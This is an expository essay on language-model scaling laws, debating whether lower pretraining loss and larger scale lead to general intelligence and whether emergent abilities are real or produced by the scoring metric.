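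Branwen describes what a model would have to learn as its predictions improve. The figures are rough and refer to single characters, which carry less information than tokens.

| Error in bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing; it guesses at random |
| 5 | How common each letter is |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
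| 2 | Enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | As much as a human who does the same task |

Most of the improvement in prediction comes from learning spelling and common phrases. Always choosing the right pronoun for a named person, instead of guessing, reduces the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Keeping track of whether a character is dead, or where an argument is going, reduces it even less. Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest", because a model that has already learned the easy patterns can improve only through something like reasoning.

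The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but a real model stops at a higher loss and may not have learned the deep patterns by then. Branwen shared these doubts, worrying that there might not be enough text to teach the subtle patterns, or that the model might keep absorbing facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3's abilities persuaded Branwen more than the theory had.

Some experiments support the argument. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work on language models that play the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the models, and it affected which moves they chose. So learning to predict a sequence can lead a network to model what lies behind it, at least for something as simple as a 64-square board. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, found that language models' average benchmark scores rise almost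 in a straight line as they compress ordinary text better. This correlation among existing models doesn't show that the trend will continue.

However, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact transformer predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity. It also shows that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Lower loss usually goes with greater intelligence, but there are exceptions.

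### From a lower loss to particular abilities

The term E in the 2022 formula is the average unavoidable uncertainty over all the text. For example, if a text says "I rolled a die and got a", the ideal predictor gives each of the six numbers a probability of one sixth, for a loss of 1.79 on the next token. No amount of intelligence improves on this. E depends on what the text is about and how a developer splits it into tokens, so the values 1.69 and 1.82 apply only to one dataset.

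The loss can keep falling after a model has passed human ability, because E is not set by how well people predict text. A scientific paper, for example, usually describes an experiment before it gives the result. A model that could reliably predict the result would be doing something the researchers couldn't, since they had to run the experiment to find out. The formula doesn't show where a model passes human ability.

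The 2020 formula has no such floor, so the loss it predicts falls to zero with enough compute, which is impossible for real text. Kaplan and colleagues knew this and estimated that their law must fail by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, at a loss of around 1.7, though they warned that the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten either way. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version took about 73,000 petaflop/s-days. The formula is now outdated and unsuitable for forecasting current models.

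A floor also changes how large an improvement looks, because the improvement should be compared with the distance that remains. A drop of 0.05 is a large part of 0.16 or even 0.25. Averaging hides improvements as well. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult step of reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 90%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5, but the average falls by only 0.0045. A user would notice the difference immediately, but it would be almost invisible on a chart of the loss.

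The same small drop in average loss could also come from learning more football results. Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher shows what the average leaves out. Their predicted losses differ by about 0.06 in the original fit and 0.03 in the corrected one, and Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU (a better optimiser may have helped). But it did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and no one could have predicted which four from the two losses alone.

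This limitation is general because a scaling law uses parameters, data and compute to predict only an average loss, not particular abilities. Kaplan and colleagues compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth for decades without revealing which technologies lie behind it. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that the loss can follow a smooth power law while some individual tasks improve with scale, some level off and some get worse. In 2020 Branwen extrapolated GPT-3's loss to a model with a thousand times the compute and got 1.24, well below the level at which Kaplan's team expected the law to fail. Branwen answered "I don't know" when asked, in an imagined dialogue, what such a model would be able to do.

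Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that this makes the strong hypothesis they describe unfalsifiable, because its supporters never specify which abilities will appear or when. They are right about any version that predicts only that surprising abilities will appear. The claim that scale is enough is more testable. It would be seriously undermined if the loss levelled off far above its floor despite larger models and fresh data, or if the loss kept falling while models stopped becoming more generally capable.

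### The trend in 2025 and 2026, and the supply of text

The loss had not levelled off by late 2026. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, drew that conclusion from figures that OpenAI published in November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the loss on held-out code in those figures has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, then released Anthropic's curve, which also falls. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss remains useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

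These charts plot loss against time, so they support the weak hypothesis only indirectly. If compute grows at a steady rate and the power law stays fixed, the loss can't suddenly start falling seven times faster. Either compute grew much faster than before, or better algorithms and data contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Someone who believes that scale is enough can treat such gains as routine engineering that gets more out of each chip. A sceptic can reply that they are new ideas, which shouldn't be necessary if the hypothesis is right.

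Data is the more obvious constraint. In the 2022 formula, even an infinitely large model can't get its loss below E + B/D^β. With Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the data penalty, B/D^β, is 0.08 in the original fit and 0.03 in the corrected one, and doubling the data removes only about a fifth of it. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion, which is 14 times what Llama 3 used. They expected larger datasets to help only if the data was high quality. Their formula doesn't cover training on the same text many times, because they fitted it to runs that used less than one full pass through the data.

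Researchers can now partly explain why the returns diminish at the rate they do. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicted the exponent for data from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows, and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. The paper's formula, which has no adjustable numbers, closely matched the results of training small models on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

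If the rate depends on the text, collecting more text of the same kind won't improve it, though a different kind of data might. A shortage of good text would be a bigger problem for the narrow version of the strong hypothesis than for the broader version, which also allows for reinforcement learning.

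## The case that scale is not enough

Most critics of the strong scaling hypothesis accept that bigger training runs lower the loss and raise test scores, but they doubt that scaling will lead to general intelligence. One reason is a shortage of good training text, though several of their objections would apply even if the supply were unlimited.

### Doing more with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell distinguish capability from intelligence. A calculator is capable because it does arithmetic better than any person, but it can't recognise that two of its procedures are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician may calculate badly and still recognise that one idea applies in many places. For example, the inverse square law describes gravity, electric charge and sound, so someone who understands it in one field can apply it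 in the others. They call this "less is more", meaning that an intelligent system explains more and more with a small stock of ideas. In their view, developers who pursue one benchmark after another have so far trained only capability.

The paper's concept of emergence comes from physics and doesn't require a sudden change. A property emerges when people can predict what a system will do from a short description, without tracking all its parts. An engineer designing a water pipe needs the pressure and the flow rate, not the position of every molecule. For a language model, the question is whether a few internal quantities explain its behaviour. Researchers can't answer that from test scores, so they have to look inside the network. The paper lists five conditions and reserves the word "emergence" for cases that meet at least some of them.

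| Condition | What would meet it | Evidence the paper weighs |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | Some scores jump with size, but it is unclear whether the network reorganises when they do |
| Criticality | The new organisation arrives quickly, as when water freezes | In one study, the loss dropped as a model acquired an internal structure for syntax |
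| Compression | The network works with a condensed version of its data | Othello models represent the board, though perhaps as a collection of rules of thumb |
| Novel bases | A small "alphabet" of elements combines to describe a lot of data | A few promising examples, including one from vision |
| Generalisation | Skills from one task work on a different kind of task | Language models can forecast some dynamical systems without extra training, but other claimed abilities proved fragile |

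A network that met these conditions would have an emergent capability. To have emergent intelligence, it would also have to use its compact concepts to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little energy. Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both groups developed a pattern of brain activity that let them infer which set applied. People could also develop it within minutes from a spoken explanation. According to the paper, no language model has yet shown this kind of reorganisation through instruction.

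That claim is debatable. A model given a rule in its prompt can often apply it immediately, and the prompt changes the network's internal activity even though the weights stay the same. Whether this counts depends on whether the change has to last.

The criteria also concern how a system reaches its answers, not how good the answers are. A machine that outdid every scientist by brute force would still count as capable but not intelligent. The argument therefore sets no limit on performance, and Krakauer and colleagues expect many of the models' capabilities to exceed human ones. But it does give a reason to expect trouble with unfamiliar problems, because a system without compact, reusable ideas depends on having seen something similar.

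*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous record was 240. In the paper's terms, this impressive capability would be evidence of intelligence if the proof rested on a compact idea that Astra could reuse in other parts of mathematics.

### The missing ingredients

Other critics name specific abilities they think more scale won't supply. One is sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little data. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, roughly 100,000 times as many.

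Sutskever, who made the compression argument for scale in 2023, now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that models generalise far worse than people do and that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He likened current models to a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He expected a student who practises for only 100 hours and still does very well to have the better career.

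Supporters of scale reply that a child doesn't start from nothing, since evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't contain anything close to the amount of text used to train a model. A better reply is that pretraining happens only once, and afterwards a model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, so the fair comparison may be with an adult learning something new.

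Continual learning is another ability that scale alone may not provide. An employee improves over months in a job, but a model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, so its only record of earlier work is the text in front of it. In June 2025 Patel gave the lack of continual learning as the main reason for doubting that AI would soon replace most office workers.

Sutton, who wrote the "Bitter Lesson" essay that supporters of scale like to quote, made a related argument that September. He said that language models learn to imitate what people write, when they should learn from the consequences of their own actions throughout their lives. He suggested that they might become another example of his lesson because they depend so heavily on human knowledge.

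Developers have responded by giving models better ways to keep notes. When a long session filled the text window of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, earlier models wrote a summary and continued from it. Each summary could lose details, such as why a fix had failed. OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes across windows and search the earlier ones. This preserves facts well, but notes may not be able to replace practice, because much of what an experienced worker has learned is hard to write down.

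LeCun thinks the missing piece is a world model, a system that predicts how a situation will change in response to an action. A machine with a world model can test a plan internally before acting. He wants the model to predict an abstract summary of the next situation instead of every pixel or word. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build such systems.

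Supporters of scale point to the Othello experiments as evidence that predicting sequences already produces world models. Krakauer and colleagues are unconvinced, citing a later study that described the model's internal representation of the board as a large "bag of heuristics". They also see only weak evidence that this representation determines the model's moves.

Some people who build the largest models partly agree. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that general intelligence might need one or two more breakthroughs, and named continual learning and learning from few examples among the gaps. All these statements predate GPT-6 Astra. The abilities in question also come in degrees, and the critics have rarely said what result would convince them that a model has one.

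### Progress without a lower loss

Critics have stronger evidence from the past few years. In his December 2026 post, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with AECI, Anthropic's in-house counterpart to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists these approximate figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
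| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. That is a big difference, since only 36 points separate GPT-4 (March 2023) from Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) on Epoch AI's own index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

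Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 ten times as much pretraining as earlier models. The additional pretraining lowered its loss and helped it score 10 points more than GPT-4o, but o3 gained more than twice as much without additional pretraining.

This comparison uses finished products and is not a controlled experiment. o3 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from the extra computation it uses to answer. The index may also overstate the gains from reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI warns that performance may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

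OpenAI's published scores for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are uneven in roughly this way. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the score rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. On OpenAI's internal design tasks, it rose only from 47.4% to 50.0%.

Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's losses that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. But gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining during those years. If so, the period shows how far other methods can go without larger pretraining runs, but not what larger runs would have achieved.

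Raw computation explains less of Anthropic's progress than many people assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Many took far fewer. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25. Some of the strongest models of 2026 therefore used less than three times as much training computation as a much weaker 2024 model. Better data and methods must account for most of the difference.

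### Ivanov's regression

Ivanov's estimate, that models with the same loss still improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models, rests on 19 open-weight reasoning models. Developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they have 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text and code newer than any of the models' training data, adjusted for differences in how the models split text into tokens, and fitted this formula:

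ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

A regression gives the values of a, b and c that bring the formula's predictions closest to the actual scores. The estimate of c, the yearly change in score among models with the same loss, is 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). If two companies start from equally good base models and one releases its finished model a year later, the formula predicts that the later model will score 6.9 points higher. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the scores.

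The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period, and 6.9 is 52% of that. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured the loss on web text, code or a mixture of other material.

The sample of nineteen models is small, and newer models tend to have both lower loss and better post-training, so the two effects are hard to separate. Restricting the analysis to one company's models moved the estimate more, but it stayed within the margin of error. The release date also reflects everything besides loss that improved over those 18 months, including cleverer methods but also more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Some developers may also have trained on the outputs of stronger closed models.

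The remaining 48% can't all be credited to scale either, because better data and better algorithms also lower the loss. The study reasonably estimates how much progress a chart of pretraining loss would miss, but it can't show how much of that progress came from new ideas and how much from additional computation.

### Is reinforcement learning more of the same?

Supporters of scale can accept all of this and reply that reinforcement learning is scaled computation too. They can cite OpenAI's o3 as evidence that scaling works beyond pretraining. When OpenAI introduced the model, it reported that large-scale reinforcement learning followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. The company had used ten times as much computation as before for both this training and the model's reasoning.

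Using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models, Toby Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when the model answers. Since 10,000 is 100 squared, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning achieves about half as much as a tenfold increase in the computation used to answer.

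Part of the reason is that a reward carries little information. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas a pass-or-fail grade after 10,000 tokens of reasoning provides at most one bit.

Ord adds that early increases were affordable because reinforcement learning started from a very low base. If it takes up 1% of a training budget, multiplying it by ten raises the total by 9%. If it takes up half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord therefore expects most future gains from this method to require longer reasoning, which developers must pay for every time someone uses the model. That would make scaling more expensive, but it wouldn't necessarily stop it.

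Even if reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both count as scale, "scale alone" still excludes any new learning principle that general intelligence might turn out to need, such as weights that keep changing while the model is in use or LeCun's kind of world model. It arguably also excludes a large amount of human expertise. Reinforcement learning requires tasks and a way to grade the answers. If specialists have to write these separately for law, biology and architecture, they are building in knowledge field by field, which Sutton's essay warned against.

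The broader hypothesis also needs a list of methods fixed in advance. If its supporters can add each new technique after it succeeds, no result could prove the hypothesis wrong.

### Failures of the models and of their critics

GPT-6 Astra still fails at many professional tasks. OpenAI reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the company's tests of professional work, and 40.9% on a set of internal data science tasks. But GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 18.1% and 30.5%, so these weaknesses may not last.

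Critics have a poor record when they predict that AI will remain unable to do a specific task. In January 2022 LeCun said that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. About a year later, chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this.

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC test in 2019. It consists of visual puzzles that people find easy, each with its own rule. Chollet expected that enlarging language models would not be enough to solve them, and for several years he was right. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, despite far more pretraining, scored 5% in 2024. Then a preview version of o3, which had trained on the public example puzzles, scored 76%. His prediction held while models relied on more pretraining, but failed once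 they also used reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 looked harder still. It places a model in small games without instructions, so the model must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored below 1%.

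According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%. OpenAI changed two settings for Astra's run, which it says were not specific to the test. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels.

This result is a serious problem for the claim that such systems can't learn efficiently in unfamiliar situations, because the test measures that ability. It is weaker evidence that scale alone is enough. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and hasn't shown what each contributed. Games with clear goals also suit reinforcement learning better than open-ended research does. Astra works out each game within a session, so continual learning over months remains untested.

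### What would settle the dispute

The most direct test would keep the method fixed and increase only the scale. A developer would choose an architecture, a recipe for the data, a set of reinforcement learning tasks and a limit on reasoning length, then train a series of models that each use ten times as much computation as the last. Outside researchers would write the test problems afterwards and include work that is hard to grade automatically. If the largest models reached expert level across the whole range of problems, the broader version of the hypothesis would be well supported. If the loss kept falling but scores on unfamiliar work levelled off well below expert level, the critics would be right that something other than scale was missing.

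A cheaper experiment could use models like those in Kaplan's comparison, where GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI could give GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning and reasoning budget as o3. If the two gains add up, it should score about 159. A score near o3's 149 would mean that the larger pretraining run contributes little once a model can reason. A score well above 159 would favour Pachocki's view that the other methods mostly harness what pretraining has already produced.

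Researchers would need a different test for continual learning. They could give a model with fixed weights and good notes the same job as a new employee for six months and compare how much each improves. If the model improved as much as the employee, and larger models with the same design did so in more kinds of work, critics would have to stop listing continual learning as a missing ingredient.

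## The case that abilities appear suddenly

The idea that a system can change in kind as it grows came to AI from physics. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same few laws govern all ordinary matter, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large collections of particles behave. One of his examples was superconductivity, in which some very cold metals carry current without resistance. Physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before anyone explained it. Logic gates raise a similar difficulty, since an engineer who knows exactly what a NAND gate does can predict almost nothing about what 200 trillion of them will do together.

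Anderson used a series of molecules to show how size affects behaviour. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits to one side of three hydrogen atoms, forming a pyramid. The laws of physics favour neither side, and the nitrogen slips through to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second. A similar molecule twice as heavy flips a tenth as often, and nobody has measured any flipping in a still heavier one. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and some crystals would keep their electrical orientation for longer than the age of the universe. Physicists call it broken symmetry when an object has a preferred direction even though the laws governing it have none.

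Nothing in that series happens at one particular size. In *Emergence*, a review of the concept across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) points out that truly sharp transitions exist only in the idealised case of infinitely many particles. McKenzie calls a property emergent if the whole has it and the parts don't, and finds that nobody has shown suddenness or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient for this. When water boils, its density drops abruptly. Yet at high enough pressure and temperature, liquid can turn into gas without a jump, so McKenzie treats the two as differing in degree. Glass, by contrast, acquires new properties as it cools without any sharp transition.

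In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used "emergence" for any change in kind that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. Uranium is a sharp case, because a chain reaction starts once enough of it is packed together. The specialisation of labour is a more gradual change.

### The 2022 definition and its evidence

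*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the best-known paper on the subject, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It again joins two ideas by describing such abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. Sharp means that scores stay near chance up to some threshold of scale, then rise well above it. Unpredictable means that extending the trend from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. A change can have one property without the other. Water boils suddenly but at a known temperature, and an ability that grows slowly can still surprise people who never measured it.

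Wei and colleagues collected published results from five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. The testers gave each model a few-shot prompt, a few solved examples followed by a new question, without changing the model's weights. Wei and colleagues then plotted each model's score against the number of operations used to train it.

Three of their cases show the pattern. The arithmetic test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. MMLU's exam questions have four choices, so guessing scores 25%. In Word in Context, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%.

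| Task and model family | Training operations, last model near chance | Training operations, first model well above chance | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, GPT-3 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.9 times |
| MMLU, Gopher | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 43 times |
| Word in Context, PaLM | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9 times |

Only the arithmetic result narrows the start of the rise to within one doubling of computation. The Gopher family had no model between 7 billion and 280 billion parameters, so its MMLU score could have climbed steadily across the gap. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) makes the general point that a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump when only five models are spread over many orders of magnitude.

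Even in arithmetic, most of the improvement came after accuracy began to rise. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition alone was below 1% for every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The largest model took about 14 times as much computation as the 13-billion-parameter one.

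The Word in Context benchmark is weaker evidence that abilities appear sharply, but the best evidence that they are unpredictable. When the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, its developers suspected a design flaw, perhaps that the model reads text in only one direction, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google then trained PaLM with about eight times GPT-3's computation, and it beat chance even though it also reads in only one direction. GPT-3's developers had drawn the wrong conclusion from its flat scores, despite knowing the model best.

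Two of the researchers behind the paper manually sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a benchmark many researchers had contributed to, to see how common such cases were. Scores improved smoothly on nearly 60 tasks. On 25, they first rose above chance with the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA model. On others, they did so only with PaLM, and on dozens more, no model beat chance. The type of task did not reliably predict a sudden rise. Tasks involving analogies or truthfulness often showed one, while arithmetic and mathematics tasks, which had supplied some of the first examples, showed one less often.

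All these thresholds describe the models of 2020 to 2022, and Wei and colleagues warned that they weren't fixed. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, although it was smaller and took less computation to train. Wei's team suggested that better data and a different way of splitting up numbers might explain this. Another team found that training on written instructions helped only models of 68 billion parameters or more, but a third soon got it to work with 11 billion. A threshold evidently depends as much on how models are built as on the ability itself. Models have also grown since then. Meta's largest Llama 3 model used 15 times as much training computation as the largest PaLM, which puts it past all three thresholds in the table.

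### Wei's replies to the critics

Critics soon argued that the jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics. Jason Wei, the paper's lead author, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that for many tasks, only the exact answer is useful. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but it's still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

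Partial credit can also give high scores to wrong answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A metric that counts wrong digits would rate 2724 as nearly right, though it is off by 7,000. Partial credit can do the same for a program that almost runs or a proof with one false step. If a model becomes useful abruptly, users experience a sudden change even if some other measure improves smoothly.

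I think this reply shows that the jumps matter, but not that they are unpredictable. If some other measure improved steadily in small models and let researchers calculate when exact answers would start to appear, the ability would still become useful quite suddenly, but it wouldn't have to be a surprise.

Wei accepts this and says such a measure would be very significant. The 2022 paper looked for one and found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved even while accuracy stayed at chance, but this didn't reveal the scale at which accuracy would rise. By 2023, Wei had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could predict that scale. The computer scientist Tianshi Li told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the critics hadn't explained how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, so the abilities were "still unpredictable".

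Wei also answers several narrower objections:

- *A smoother metric removes the jump.* It does for some tasks but not all. When models transliterate words from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss bends sharply at the threshold.
- *The jump comes from the horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the computation by ten.* Wei redrew the arithmetic chart with an ordinary axis, and the spike was still there.
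- *With enough model sizes, the curve would be smooth.* Wei grants that one extra parameter won't lift a model from 50% to 90%. But the line would still be flat up to some point and then rise, and the flat part gives no hint of the rise. Researchers could predict some of GPT-4's losses from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation, while other behaviours were unpredictable even from models with half the computation.

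Wei's most persuasive examples are tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. Extending the trend from the small models would predict further decline. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, shows a similar pattern. Small models do worse with it than when they answer directly, and the benefit appeared only at around 10^23 training operations. Wei's explanation is that small models can't sustain a long chain of reasoning and make more mistakes when they try.

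### Is it all in-context learning?

Some researchers accept the curves but think they show the growth of a single skill, in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt. Every few-shot prompt contains solved examples, so a model that gets better at this skill will improve at many tasks at once. On this view, the larger models didn't acquire arithmetic, word unscrambling and phonetic transliteration separately. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow written requests, might likewise raise scores by teaching it rules of thumb without adding any ability to reason.

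Berti and colleagues report that in 2023 Lu and colleagues tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks without giving them examples. The models did only slightly better than guessing, and the emergent abilities disappeared on all but two tasks. These were a quiz on Hindu knowledge, which depends on memory, and a grammar test with nonsense words, which depends on linguistic form. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent reasoning abilities require in-context learning.

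Solved examples also show what the user wants, which weakens that conclusion. A base model given only a question may well continue with more questions, as on a worksheet. Failure without examples can therefore mean that the prompt left the task unclear, not that the model lacked the ability.

The survey also describes an experiment by Elhady and colleagues that avoids this problem. They further trained two copies of Llama 2, a model trained mainly on English, one on Basque alone and the other on a mixture of Basque and 20% English. The two copies ended up equally good at predicting Basque text. But partway through training, the copy trained with some English jumped by eight points on multiple-choice tests in Basque, while the other showed no such jump.

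To find out why, the researchers tested both copies on wordless puzzles, such as picking the largest number in a list, where the model had to infer the rule from examples. The copy trained on Basque alone lost nearly all of its in-context learning within 2,000 training steps, while the other kept more than 94% of it. This is good evidence that in-context learning matters, though the Basque-only copy's weights also changed far more, so it may have lost other things too.

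Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't account for why in-context learning itself improves with scale. In some of the research in the survey, this skill also appears after a plateau during training. The explanation also doesn't account for why, with similar prompts, arithmetic improved sharply at about 10^22 operations and Word in Context only at more than 10^24. A single skill should have improved both at about the same point, unless each task also requires other abilities.

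The 2023 experiment is also old for this field, and Berti and colleagues doubt that it applies to later models such as o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. But these models have had a lot of post-training, so their success doesn't establish what scale did on its own.

### Why it matters whether anyone can see an ability coming

People who hold this view worry about the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Ganguli and colleagues compare it to the weather, where seasonal averages are much easier to forecast than individual days. The predictable loss makes a larger model look like a safe investment, but the model could unexpectedly gain a harmful ability. In Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), Steinhardt had already argued that emergent behaviour creates emergent risks. The *International Scientific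 Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) still left open whether anyone could predict a new model's abilities, and how far ahead.

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) thinks the difficulty has a more fundamental cause than the choice of metric. Havlík notes that changing one of a neural network's starting weights by about 10^-10 can affect the result as much as redrawing all of them at random. This sensitivity is a reason to doubt that anyone will derive a model's abilities from its individual neurons. It's a much weaker reason to doubt forecasts based on trends, since the loss still follows a smooth curve.

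If abilities do appear without warning, testing small models can't show that a larger one is safe. Testing the larger model directly helps, but only with abilities that testers think to look for. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. GPT-3 could do this all along, so this kind of surprise doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

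If an ability appears sharply but predictably, developers can prepare for it before starting the training run. They should be able to catch an unpredicted ability while it's still weak by testing each slightly larger model, provided it grows gradually. Both precautions fail only when an ability is both sharp and unpredictable, in which case the first model to have it may already be good at it.

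## The case that the jumps come from the metric

Some critics accept the charts that Wei and colleagues collected but attribute the jumps in them to the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that a family of models can improve steadily at a task while its score stays near zero and then jumps. They mainly blame metrics that give no credit for partly right answers, but also tests with too few questions to detect the rare successes of small models.

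### How a steady rise becomes a step

Suppose a model has to write a ten-token answer and gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact match, the answer counts only if all ten tokens are right, which happens with probability p^10.

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right (p^10) |
|---|---|---|
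| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors from the average answer but adds less than 3 percentage points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 removes two more errors and adds 32 points. A plot of the last column therefore shows an ability appearing from almost nothing, even though the errors in the middle column decline steadily.

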